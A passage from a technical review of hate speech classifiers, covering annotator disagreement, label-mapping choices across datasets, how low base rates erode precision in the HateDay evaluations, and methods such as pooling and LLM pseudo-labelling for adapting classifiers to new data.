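| Accuracy, disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Average confidence when wrong on a hate/offensive dispute | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The overall accuracy of 0.69 does not show the 22-point gap between undisputed and disputed posts. The version trained on majority labels was also confident when it was wrong, because its training data did not distinguish posts labeled unanimously from those decided by a single vote. The separate output layers made the model less confident on disputed posts but not more accurate.

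A little probability shows how much of the gap a better model could close. Suppose that 60 per cent of all possible annotators would call a certain post hate and 40 per cent would call it offensive. Three annotators chosen at random produce one of these results:

- all three say hate: 0.6³ = 0.216
- two say hate, one says offensive: 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432
- one says hate, two say offensive: 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.288
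- all three say offensive: 0.4³ = 0.064

The recorded label is "hate" with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. A classifier that knew the opinion of every possible annotator would answer "hate", and it would be wrong 35 per cent of the time. On the panels that split, the majority says hate in 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.288) = 60 per cent of cases, so even this ideal classifier would get only 60 per cent of such posts right. In general, the highest accuracy that any classifier can expect is

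maximum accuracy = average over posts of max_y p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the labelling procedure gives post x the label y. Larger panels raise the maximum slowly when opinion is divided. With five annotators instead of three, it rises from 65 to 68 per cent in the example.

BERT's 58 per cent on disputed posts is close to the 60 per cent in this example. Opinion on the real posts may be more or less evenly divided than in the example, so the calculation does not prove that BERT has reached its limit. It does mean that the researchers cannot use the 22-point gap to measure how much BERT can still improve.

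Corrected labels need the same caution. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) relabelled 76 disputed tweets from HateXplain's test set and changed 37 of the labels, or 48.7 per cent, which they call an error rate. But they used the United Nations' definition of hate speech and read other tweets by the same users, while HateXplain's annotators had relied mainly on their own judgement. Many of the 37 new labels may therefore be correct under the new criteria without showing that the original labels were wrong under the old ones. The three relabellers, all among the paper's own authors, reached an alpha of only 0.52 before they resolved their differences by discussion. Because they relabelled only disputed tweets, the 48.7 per cent does not apply to HateXplain as a whole.

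Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed at the labelling stage, for example by rating harm from 1 to 5 instead of using separate "hate" and "offensive" categories. Their experiment is too narrow to rule out a fix through better training methods. As they acknowledge, averaging the 106 output layers turns the separate opinions back into something like a majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who label alike and trains on the groups' labels. On hate speech, its best method beat majority voting in most of the languages tested. The results may differ because a group supplies many more labelled posts than a single annotator. Some annotators labelled as few as 50 of HateXplain's training posts.

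### One rule or many opinions

Whether disagreement between annotators is a fault depends on what the dataset is for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In descriptive annotation, the dataset's makers ask annotators for their own opinions and keep the differences. In prescriptive annotation, the makers set out one view in detailed guidelines and train annotators to apply it.

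They tested both approaches on 200 of Davidson and colleagues' tweets, with three groups of 20 annotators. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
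|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa is low in the first and third groups, although their members agreed on more than 70 per cent of the tweets, because one answer was much more common than the other and chance alone would produce agreement about two-thirds of the time. The short definition produced no more agreement than asking annotators for their opinions, and the two groups did not systematically differ in which tweets they disputed. People given a one- or two-sentence definition seem to fall back on their own views. This helps explain Ross and colleagues' alpha of 0.29 and the low agreement in Korre and colleagues' experiment.

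The case for prescriptive annotation is strongest when someone has to enforce a policy. A platform needs a classifier that applies its rules consistently, and users can read and criticise a written rule. Disagreement between annotators also helps the dataset's makers find careless annotators or gaps in the guidelines. But the approach has considerable drawbacks. Annotators need training, no set of guidelines covers every post, and somebody has to decide whose view to write down. Guidelines reduce bias without removing it, and high agreement can even conceal it, since annotators who all misread a dialect in the same way would still have a high kappa.

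Descriptive annotation suits a researcher who wants to know how opinions differ. It can show that people in eight countries judge sexually explicit language very differently, while nearly all condemn support for mass murder. A developer can also use the full set of votes to estimate what share of users would accept a classifier's decision. But measuring opinion reliably requires many annotators from the population in question. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected ratings from 641 people for only 15 posts. And since no answer counts as wrong, the dataset's makers cannot easily tell a sincere opinion from a mistake.

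Röttger and colleagues don't prefer one approach to the other, but they criticise datasets that follow neither, whose makers give annotators loose instructions and then reduce their votes to a single label. HateXplain fits that description because its annotators relied largely on their own judgement, as in descriptive annotation, but most researchers train on the majority label as if the annotators had applied a single rule. For a moderation classifier, the prescriptive approach is the better starting point, and a descriptive survey of the same posts can then show which users disagree with the rule.

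### The label mapping

Researchers who reuse a dataset often change its labels without new annotation. Davidson and colleagues' published data contain 1,430 tweets with the majority label "hate", 19,190 with "offensive" and 4,163 with "neither". By the rule described earlier, Shubeli and colleagues also count a majority-"offensive" tweet as hate if at least one annotator chose "hate". These tweets make up 69.8 per cent of their hate class, and the 1,430 majority-hate tweets make up the other 30.2 per cent. The class therefore contains about 1,430 / 0.302 ≈ 4,740 tweets, 3.3 times as many as the original.

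Other studies have labeled the same tweets using different rules. The last column below gives the result for a tweet with two votes for "offensive" and one for "hate".

| Mapping rule | Hate | Not hate | Share hate | Tweet with votes offensive, offensive, hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only majority "hate" counts as hate (Antypas and Camacho-Collados) | 1,430 | 23,353 | 6% | Not hate |
| "Hate" and "offensive" both count as positive (Swamy and colleagues) | 20,620 | 4,163 | 83% | Positive |
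| Only majority "hate" counts, and offensive tweets are dropped (Zagidullina and colleagues) | 1,430 | 4,163 | 26% | Dropped |
| Majority "hate", or majority "offensive" with a vote for "hate" (Shubeli and colleagues) | about 4,740 | about 4,160 | 53% | Hate |

A classifier that reproduced Davidson and colleagues' majority labels perfectly would have a macro-F1 of only 0.59 under Shubeli and colleagues' rule. It would flag 1,430 tweets as hate, all correctly, so its precision on hate would be 1. But it would miss roughly 3,310 tweets that the rule counts as hate and most annotators called offensive, which lowers its recall to 0.30 and its F1 on hate to 0.46. Its F1 on the "not hate" class would be 0.72. The resulting macro-F1 is lower than that of many of the models that lost accuracy on a new collection.

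Labeling a tweet as hate on a single vote preserves the judgment of annotators who see an attack that the majority overlooks, and it gives the training set far more examples of hate. It also lets one annotator overrule two. Many of the added tweets come from the "offensive" category, which correlated strongly with African American English, whereas the majority-hate tweets had almost no correlation with it. Adding them could therefore associate the hate label with the dialect.

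Shubeli and colleagues treated single votes differently in HateXplain. They dropped posts with the majority label "offensive", even those with one vote for "hate", and counted posts without a majority as "not hate". With three annotators and three labels, a post has no majority only if each label received one vote. So one vote for "hate" can make a Davidson tweet hateful, while a HateXplain post with one vote for each label counts as "not hate". When a model trained on one of these datasets does badly on the other, part of the loss comes from the different ways the labels were mapped.

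Labels can differ even between the training and test sets of one dataset. According to *Towards Interpretable Multilingual Detection of Hate Speech against Immigrants and Women* (2020), annotators labelled 98 per cent of the tweets with the hashtags "#BuildThatWall" or "#BuildTheWall" as hate speech in HatEval's official training set, but 35 per cent in the test set. For tweets containing a common insult for women, the share fell from 78 to 43 per cent. A classifier that learned from the training set to flag every tweet with one of the hashtags would be wrong on 65 per cent of them in the test set.

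The test tweets with these hashtags may have been milder, in which case part of the difference is a shift in the text. But the paper also quotes test tweets that annotators labelled harmless and reports that similar training tweets were labelled hateful. One of the quoted tweets only asks readers to share the post and adds the hashtag. No classifier can get both kinds right from the text alone, so inconsistent labels cause some of the errors behind the low official HatEval scores.

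## What happens when hate is rare

A classifier's flags become less reliable as hateful posts become rarer, even if nothing else changes. This matters because most labelled datasets contain far more hate than Twitter does. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) report in *NaijaHate* that 31 per cent of posts in English hate speech datasets are hateful. In a random sample of about 30,000 tweets from Nigeria, they found only 49 hateful ones, or 0.16 per cent.

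### Precision and the base rate

Precision depends on three numbers: the base rate, π; recall, here called the detection rate or true positive rate (TPR); and the false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags. Out of all posts, a fraction π·TPR are hateful and flagged, and a fraction (1−π)·FPR are harmless and flagged. Precision is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

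precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR)

Suppose a classifier catches 80 per cent of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. In a test set of 1,000 posts, half of them hateful, it flags 400 hateful posts and 25 harmless ones, a precision of 94 per cent. In a stream of 100,000 tweets, 700 of them hateful, it flags 560 hateful tweets and 4,965 harmless ones, a precision of about 10 per cent.

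| Share of posts that are hateful | Precision | F1, hate class |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.86 |
| 31% | 88% | 0.84 |
| 5% | 46% | 0.58 |
| 0.7% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 0.16% | 2.5% | 0.05 |

At a base rate of 0.7 per cent, this classifier would have to cut its false alarms from one harmless post in 20 to about one in 180 for half of its flags to be correct. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives a case with a more accurate classifier. If there is one positive example for every 100 negatives, and a classifier catches every positive and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the negatives, half of its flags are still wrong.

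ROC AUC does not reflect any of this. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Each rate is calculated within one class, so neither depends on how common hate is. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) shows that the ROC curve stays the same when the base rate changes, while the precision-recall curve shifts predictably. If the scores of hateful and harmless posts follow two bell curves of equal width, the classifier above has a ROC AUC of 0.96 in every row of the table.

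The base rate can change which of two classifiers is better. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues show this for F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020). For example, a more cautious classifier than the one above might catch only 40 per cent of hateful posts but wrongly flag only 0.5 per cent of the rest. When half the posts are hateful, its F1 on the hate class is 0.57, against 0.86 for the classifier above. When 0.7 per cent are hateful, its F1 is higher, at 0.38 against 0.18. A team that picks its classifier on a balanced test set may therefore pick the one that does worse when hate is rare.

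For this reason, many researchers prefer average precision to ROC AUC for rare classes. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that it is generally better. They show that it can unduly favour improvements for subgroups in which positive labels are more common. In hate speech detection, these could be the groups that already attract the most hateful posts. Siblini et al. (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, recalculate precision-based scores for one fixed reference class ratio so that scores from different datasets can be compared.

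### One day of tweets

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, tested classifiers on tweets in which hate speech was as common as it is on Twitter itself. They used a dataset of all of the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, which another team had collected about ten minutes after posting. After removing retweets, they drew 240,000 tweets at random, 20,000 for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and each of four countries where English dominates Twitter (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators per language or country practised until their Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7, then followed detailed guidelines to label every tweet in their sample as hateful, offensive or neutral. Each tweet was given the majority label.

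When hate is this rare, even occasional labelling mistakes matter. Suppose a single annotator wrongly marks 1 per cent of harmless tweets as hateful. In 100,000 tweets with 700 hateful ones, that produces about 990 false hateful labels, more than the 700 genuine ones. If three annotators make such mistakes independently, a majority will wrongly mark only about 30 tweets as hateful. Real annotators tend to mislabel the same tweets, so a majority vote removes fewer errors than this, but it is still essential.

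Hateful tweets made up an average of 0.7 per cent of the samples. The share was 1.7 per cent in India, 1.0 per cent in German tweets, 0.4 per cent in English tweets and 0.2 per cent in Kenya. Offensive tweets were more common than hateful ones in every sample, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese.

Tonneau and colleagues then ran existing classifiers on these tweets without further training. For each language or country, they tested up to five of the most downloaded open hate speech models, most of them based on BERT, along with Google's Perspective API and two prompted language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they ran the same models on samples from existing academic datasets and on HateCheck's constructed test sentences. Mean average precision was 9.4 per cent on HateDay, 40 per cent on the academic datasets and 87.2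 per cent on HateCheck.

The best classifier in each language had a mean average precision of 23.1 per cent across the five European languages, against 9.3 per cent across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The prompted models did worst. On English tweets, Llama 3.1 scored 4.6 per cent, compared with 10.1 per cent for Perspective. But the scoring method put the prompted models at a disadvantage. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model about a tweet three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as its score. This score has only four possible values, so it cannot rank the tweets that a model called hateful all three times. Using the probabilities of the two possible answers, as Shubeli and colleagues did with Llama 3, would have given a finer ranking.

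### What HateCheck tests

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* to find specific weaknesses that one overall score hides. They listed possible tests from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate, then kept 29. Of these, 18 cover different ways of expressing hate and 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hate. They wrote 3,728 short English cases for the tests, most from templates in which they swapped the name of the group. Five annotators checked each case, with a kappa of 0.93. A later multilingual version covers ten languages with 36,582 cases, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). Tonneau and colleagues used HateCheck for six of HateDay's eight languages.

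Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of BERT on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and another on Founta and colleagues', then compared both with Perspective. The table gives the percentage of cases each model classified correctly.

| Test | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred ("I hate immigrants") | Hateful | 89 | 91 | 99 |
| Hate with spaces between letters | Hateful | 44 | 38 | 74 |
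| Swearing that attacks nobody | Not hateful | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Abuse of an individual ("You make me sick") | Not hateful | 28 | 55 | 85 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 40 | 33 | 28 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hateful | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 27 | 33 | 16 |
| All 3,728 cases | – | 63 | 60 | 77 |

Swearing alone did not mislead any of the three classifiers, but all of them mislabeled harmless sentences that contain the words of a hateful one. A moderator who relied on them would often silence people who object to hate. Both BERT versions had a macro-F1 of about 0.70 on held-out tweets from their own datasets, and those scores did not reveal these failures.

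Hateful cases make up 68.8 per cent of HateCheck, so a program that called everything hateful would be right 69 per cent of the time, more often than either BERT version. Random scores would give an average precision of 69 per cent, so a mean of 87.2 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test only shows the absence of one particular weakness. They recommend using HateCheck alongside tests on real posts, not instead of them.

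### How much of the gap the base rate explains

Tonneau and colleagues conclude from HateDay that academic datasets greatly overestimate how well classifiers perform in the real world. They are right about the precision a user would get. But their scores do not establish that the classifiers are worse at telling hateful tweets from others on HateDay, because average precision falls as hate becomes rarer, even when a classifier's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

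| Test set | Average precision of random scores | Mean average precision of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| HateDay | about 0.7% | 9.4% |
| Academic datasets | about 31% for English | 40% |
| HateCheck | about 69% | 87.2% |

The classifiers beat random scores by a factor of 13 on HateDay but only 1.3 on HateCheck. Even a perfect classifier could beat random scores on HateCheck by a factor of at most 1.5, so this ratio is no fairer a measure than the raw score.

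The Nigerian data allow a better check. Tonneau and colleagues tested classifiers on three sets of tweets. Mean average precision was 74 per cent on held-out tweets from their training collection (just under 30 per cent hateful), 82 per cent on the tweets that ten classifiers had scored highest (50 per cent hateful) and 21 per cent on the random sample (0.16 per cent hateful). Their own model, pretrained on 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets, scored 83 per cent on the held-out tweets and 34 per cent on the random ones.

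On the random tweets, the top-scored 1 per cent contained about 60 per cent of the hateful ones. At a base rate of 0.16 per cent, this means a false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent and a precision of about 10 per cent. With the same detection and false-alarm rates on the held-out tweets, precision would be 96 per cent. That is as good as one could expect from a classifier with an average precision of 83 per cent, so the fall in average precision to 34 per cent is not evidence that the classifier got worse. Random tweets may even be easier to classify, because most of them resemble neither hate nor insults, whereas a collection built by searching for hate contains many tweets that resemble hate but aren't hateful.

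Comparing classifiers on the same tweets avoids the problem and shows real differences. XLM-T, a multilingual encoder pretrained on tweets, had an average precision of 84 per cent on held-out HateXplain posts after fine-tuning on HateXplain. On the random Nigerian tweets it scored 0.6 per cent, not far above the 0.16 per cent expected from random scores. After fine-tuning on Nigerian tweets, the same encoder scored 22.5 per cent. One error of the HateXplain version was giving very high scores to a common Hausa greeting because it contains a word spelled like an English slur for Jews.

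All these scores are uncertain because the samples contain few hateful tweets. The Kenyan sample in HateDay has only 31. Each one ranked at the very top adds about 3 points to average precision, so three such tweets would be enough to produce the whole Kenyan score of 9.1 per cent, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 15.

To get around this, Brabec and colleagues recommend measuring the detection rate and the false-alarm rate on a test set with plenty of examples of both classes, rather than shrinking the rare class to match its real share. The formula then gives precision at any base rate. The method assumes that the positive examples in the test set resemble those found in actual use, which is doubtful when they were collected by keyword search.

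### Offensive tweets and overlooked targets

The formula treats the false-alarm rate as fixed, but the rate depends on the mix of harmless tweets, because some are much harder to classify than others. In HateDay, offensive tweets made up an average of 32 per cent of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample. They outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking in the Arabic, English, Portuguese, Kenyan and US samples. They made up more of the top-ranked tweets where they were more common relative to hateful tweets.

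In an invented example, a classifier flags 80 per cent of hateful tweets, 20 per cent of offensive ones and 0.1 per cent of neutral ones, and 700 of every 100,000 tweets are hateful.

- If offensive tweets are 2.5 times as common as hateful ones, it flags 560 hateful tweets, 350 offensive ones and about 98 neutral ones. Its precision is 56 per cent.
- If they are 19 times as common, it flags 560 hateful, 2,660 offensive and 86 neutral tweets. Its precision is 17 per cent.

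The base rate is the same, and the classifier treats each kind of tweet as it did before. This problem would not show up in a test set that leaves out offensive tweets, as some of the label mappings described earlier do.

Tonneau and colleagues also read neutral tweets with high scores. Many mentioned hate without endorsing it, such as one asking which political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". HateCheck exposes the same confusion between using and mentioning hate. Other tweets differed from hateful text by only a few letters, and some replies may have been hateful but made no sense without the conversation. Because of such errors, Tonneau and colleagues advise against letting public classifiers remove tweets automatically, and estimate that people would have to review at least a tenth of all tweets to catch more than 80 per cent of the hate.

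Annotators had disagreed more often about the hateful tweets that the best classifiers missed (those outside the top-scored 1 per cent). Attacks on political groups were over-represented among the missed tweets in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks based on gender in 7. Political hate, such as "Greens are vermin", made up to two-thirds of all hate in the German sample, yet few academic datasets concentrate on it.

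Tonneau and colleagues therefore compared two profiles for each language or country: the share of existing datasets devoted to each kind of target, and the share of HateDay's hateful tweets aimed at it. The similarity of the two profiles had a correlation of 0.76 with the best classifier's average precision. The number of labelled posts had no significant correlation with average precision (−0.47, p = 0.13). They infer that covering the right targets matters more than the size of the dataset.

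The explanation is plausible, but the correlation is based on 12 data points, and differences in how common hate is may account for some of it. Average precision tends to be higher where hate is more common, regardless of what the datasets cover. India has both the highest average precision, 43 per cent, and the highest share of hateful tweets.

### A second evaluation of the same day

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, went back to 21 September 2022 and analysed 540,000 tweets. For each of the same languages and countries, they took 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 sampled in proportion to likes, replies and shares. This time they defined hate by Twitter's own policy, which protected groups such as those defined by race, religion or gender, but not political groups. Hateful tweets averaged 0.29 per cent across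 the eight languages. In German the share was 0.25 per cent, a quarter of the HateDay figure, so the base rate depends heavily on the definition.

| Sample | Best average precision, HateDay | Hateful share, 2026 | Best average precision, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 38% | 0.60% | 31% |
| India | 43% | 0.56% | 28% |
| Turkish | 7% | 0.50% | 2% |
| Spanish | 34% | 0.32% | 28% |
| Arabic | 10% | 0.25% | 8% |
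| German | 19% | 0.25% | 12% |
| Kenya | 9% | 0.20% | 10% |
| English | 10% | 0.19% | 11% |
| Nigeria | 31% | 0.17% | 5% |
| United States | 12% | 0.17% | 7% |
| Indonesian | 11% | 0.12% | 8% |
| Portuguese | 15% | 0.11% | 21% |

In the 2026 columns, the correlation between base rate and score across the 12 samples is about 0.5. It rises to almost 0.8 without Turkish, a language that Perspective does not support. Differences in base rate alone could therefore produce a correlation as large as the one between scores and target coverage. Turkish is also the best evidence that base rates do not explain everything, because hate is nearly as common in the Turkish sample as in the French one, but the best score is 2 per cent for Turkish and 31 per cent for French.

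Such scores can be unstable, as the Nigerian result shows. In HateDay, a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets scored 31 per cent. The same classifier was among those tested in 2026, when none scored above 5 per cent. HateDay's guidelines drew partly on the definition used to label that classifier's training data, so the change of definition probably explains much of the drop. The 2026 sample had only 51 hateful tweets, so chance may also explain some of it.

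The best conventional classifiers still ranked most hateful tweets near the top, with about half in the highest-scored 3.2 per cent of tweets. Flagging that 3.2 per cent would give a precision of less than 5 per cent, because only 0.29 per cent of tweets are hateful. In a dataset where 31 per cent of tweets are hateful, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 88 per cent. Annotators agreed moderately (kappa 0.50), so some apparent errors are tweets on which people also disagree.

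The 2026 evaluation also included GPT-5.1, a much more capable model than the two prompted ones in HateDay. Tonneau and colleagues gave it a definition of hate speech but no examples, and asked for a single verdict on each tweet. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but its precision was very low. At this base rate, even if a model caught every hateful tweet and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others, more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

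Both evaluations cover a single day, and the share of hateful tweets can change within months, as it did in Florio and colleagues' Italian tweets. When hate is very rare, precision rises almost in proportion to that share, so if the share doubled, the same classifier's flags would be correct nearly twice as often.

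## Methods for adapting a classifier to new data

A team that moves a classifier to a new source of posts can train it on more of the old datasets, continue its pretraining on unlabelled posts from the new source, have a large language model label those posts, or pay people to label them. The methods differ widely in cost, and some help with only one kind of dataset shift.

### Pooling older datasets

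Pooling means training on several existing datasets at once, so that what the classifier learns doesn't depend on a single search or annotation team. Antypas and Camacho-Collados fine-tuned four encoders on 58,213 tweets from their merged collection and averaged macro-F1 over twelve test sets. They compared this average with that of the best single training set.

The pooled set was up to 50 times larger than the best single set. A sample from the pool served as a control for size. It was as large as the best single set and contained tweets from every dataset in proportion, half of them hateful.

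| Encoder | Best single dataset | Pooled sample of the same size | All pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeLMs | 0.610 | 0.640 | 0.707 |
| BERTweet | 0.583 | 0.686 | 0.701 |
| RoBERTa | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.697 |
| BERT | 0.572 | 0.614 | 0.679 |

At equal size, the pooled sample scored 3 to 10 points higher than single datasets, so volume alone does not explain the gain. However, this comparison changed the class balance as well as the variety of the data. Only about a quarter of the examples in the best single dataset for TimeLMs were hateful.

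A more serious problem is that the pooled classifier had trained on tweets from all twelve test sources. On a test set about prejudice against East Asian people during the pandemic, TimeLMs scored 0.098 after training on the best single dataset and 0.680 after training on the pool, which contained about 3,000 tweets from the same collection. The average of 0.707 therefore measures how well one classifier performs on twelve sources included in its training data.

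To test classifiers on a source outside the training pool, Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected tweets from International Women's Day and the International Day Against Homophobia, Transphobia and Biphobia in 2022. One expert labelled 151 of them harmless and 20 hateful. TimeLMs scored 0.637 when trained on all the data, 0.593 on the best single set and 0.706 on the small balanced sample. The balanced sample also beat the full pool for the other three encoders. With 20 hateful tweets, each one changes recall by five points, so the result is only a hint that balance may matter more than volume on new material.

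Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on two of three datasets (Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain) and tested it on the third. The mean ROC AUC was 0.731, compared with 0.672 when BERT was trained on only one of the other datasets. When they cut the pooled training data to the size of the largest single source, the mean was still 0.725, so nearly all of the modest gain came from the variety of the data.

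Pooling datasets requires a single label mapping, even when their labelling rules differ. *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning* (Yuan and Rizoiu, 2022) avoids this by giving each of nine datasets its own output layer on a shared BERT, much as Yuan and colleagues did with two datasets and an older encoder. For an unseen dataset, the output layers can vote on whether a post is harmful, so small datasets count as much as large ones. Alternatively, a new output layer can be trained on all the datasets together, but then the large ones dominate. When Yuan and Rizoiu left out each dataset in turn, the shared model generalised better than single-dataset models in seven of nine cases. Their "harmful" class includes offensive posts, so this result is for a broader task than hate speech detection.

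### Training on unlabelled posts

Unlabelled posts from the target data are usually free, and continued pretraining can use them to adapt a model. Bose and colleagues trained HateBERT further to predict masked words in unlabelled tweets from the target dataset, then fine-tuned it on labelled tweets from the source dataset. They did this for all six source-target pairs of the Davidson, Waseem and HatEval datasets, with every kind of abuse merged into one class.

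Mean macro-F1 rose from 0.612 to 0.629. Most of the gain came from the two transfers to the Davidson data, where the score rose 7.0 points for the classifier trained on Waseem and 4.0 for the one trained on HatEval. Gains and losses in the other four transfers almost cancelled out. Pretraining on the target tweets alone worked better than pretraining on both source and target tweets, which gave a mean of 0.610.

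Further pretraining also raised the mean ROC AUC from 0.672 to 0.711 in Shubeli and colleagues' experiments. Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection*, continued BERT's pretraining on 2.8 million forum texts in four languages. This raised overall macro-F1 by 1.5 points when they fine-tuned on seven labelled datasets and by 0.6 points when they fine-tuned on sixteen. Further pretraining seems to help less when more labelled data is available.

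Unsupervised domain adaptation tries to make more use of the same unlabelled posts. Bose and colleagues tested four such methods, all designed for sentiment classification, where a model trained on book reviews might be applied to reviews of kitchen appliances. The methods' mean macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.498 to 0.568, below the 0.612 that HateBERT scored without adaptation.

Two of the methods rely on pivots, which are words that occur often in both collections and predict the label in the source collection. The model learns to predict the pivots from the other words in a tweet, which is meant to connect the vocabularies of the two collections. This suits sentiment analysis, where a word like "excellent" is praise in reviews of many different products, but fewer words signal abuse so consistently. Bose and colleagues counted a pivot as consistent if abusive tweets containing it clearly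 outnumbered harmless ones in both collections, or the reverse in both. In the transfer from Waseem to Davidson, where one of the pivot methods performed worst, only 18.8 per cent of pivots were consistent. In the transfer from HatEval to Davidson, where the same method performed best, 51.4 per cent were consistent, because many of those pivots were swear words.

This count partly reflects the share of abusive tweets in each dataset, which is 27 per cent in the Waseem data and 83 per cent in the Davidson data. A word like "today", if it were equally common in abusive and harmless tweets, would appear in about 0.37 abusive tweets per harmless one in the Waseem data and 4.9 in the Davidson data. It would count as an inconsistent pivot even though its meaning and use had not changed.

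The other two methods are adversarial. They train the encoder until a second classifier can no longer predict which collection a tweet came from. This training uses no target labels, so the encoder can place abusive target tweets among harmless source tweets. Some of these errors are unavoidable when the base rates differ. If the method succeeds completely for Waseem to Davidson, the target tweets have the same distribution of vectors as the source tweets, and a classifier that flags 27 per cent of the source will also flag 27 per cent of the target. But 83 per cent of the target tweets are abusive, so even if every flag is right, the classifier misses two-thirds of the abuse and its macro-F1 is at most 0.43. The two methods scored 0.356 and 0.280 on this transfer.

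The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the older methods because none of them started from HateBERT. One pivot method kept its encoder frozen during the final training. When it started from HateBERT with nothing frozen, its mean score rose from 0.568 to 0.608, so its weaker setup explains much of its deficit. Even with these changes, it did no better than HateBERT without adaptation.

### Having a language model label the new posts

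The largest gains without human labels come from pseudo-labels, which a model assigns and the classifier then learns from as if people had assigned them. Shubeli and colleagues compared several sources of pseudo-labels on the six transfers between their three datasets. Each transfer started with a BERT model fine-tuned on the source dataset and 2,671 to 5,000 unlabelled posts from the target dataset.

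In self-training, BERT supplies its own pseudo-labels:

1. The source-trained BERT gives every post in the pool a probability of hate.
2. Posts with a probability of at least 0.85 for either class enter a new training set with that class as the label.
3. Training restarts from the source-trained BERT and uses only this set.
4. The updated model scores the pool again, and the cycle repeats up to six times.

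Self-training lowered the mean ROC AUC from 0.672 to 0.647. A classifier that has wrongly learned to associate football with abuse will confidently label football posts as abusive, and self-training then trains it on those wrong labels. On both transfers from HatEval, no post reached the confidence threshold, so self-training had no effect.

Replacing BERT's labels with those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct reversed the result. Llama's score for each post was the average over the ten prompts described earlier. A post entered the training set only if one class reached 0.85, so a post with a score of 0.92 was labeled hate, one with 0.06 was labeled harmless, and one with 0.70 was left out. One round of fine-tuning on these posts raised BERT to 0.861. Llama itself scored 0.874, so BERT gained most of the larger model's advantage.

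On the Davidson data, BERT scored higher than Llama, the model that had labelled BERT's training posts (0.967 against 0.945). Only 7.3 per cent of Llama's confident labels there were wrong, and scattered errors tend to average out in training. On HatEval and HateXplain, where 24.2 and 35.2 per cent of the confident labels were wrong, BERT scored about three points lower than Llama.

### When human labels start to pay

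Shubeli and colleagues then simulated collecting human labels by revealing the datasets' existing labels, 200 posts at a time. After each batch, they restarted from the source-trained BERT and fine-tuned it on both the pseudo-labelled and human-labelled posts. If a post had both kinds of label, they used the human one.

| Training on the target data | Human labels | Mean ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.672 |
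| BERT's own pseudo-labels | 0 | 0.647 |
| BERT's pseudo-labels where it agrees with Llama | 0 | 0.778 |
| Llama's pseudo-labels | 0 | 0.861 |
| Human labels only | 200 | 0.765 |
| Llama's pseudo-labels and human labels, posts chosen at random | 200 | 0.865 |
| Human labels only | 2,000 | 0.891 |
| Llama's pseudo-labels and human labels, posts chosen at random | 2,000 | 0.899 |
| Best combination for each transfer | 2,000 | 0.914 |

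With 200 human labels, adding pseudo-labels raised performance by ten points. Matching that result with human labels alone took more than 1,000 of them. With 2,000 human labels, pseudo-labels added less than one point.

The researchers also measured how many human labels it took to beat the best method without them, which was either Llama itself or BERT trained on Llama's labels, depending on the transfer. It took 200 labels for both transfers into the Davidson data, 400 and 600 for HatEval, and 800 for HateXplain. With 2,000 labels, the average gain over the best method without human labels was 6.9 points on HatEval, 2.4 on HateXplain and 0.5 on Davidson, where that method already scored above 0.96 and had little room to improve.

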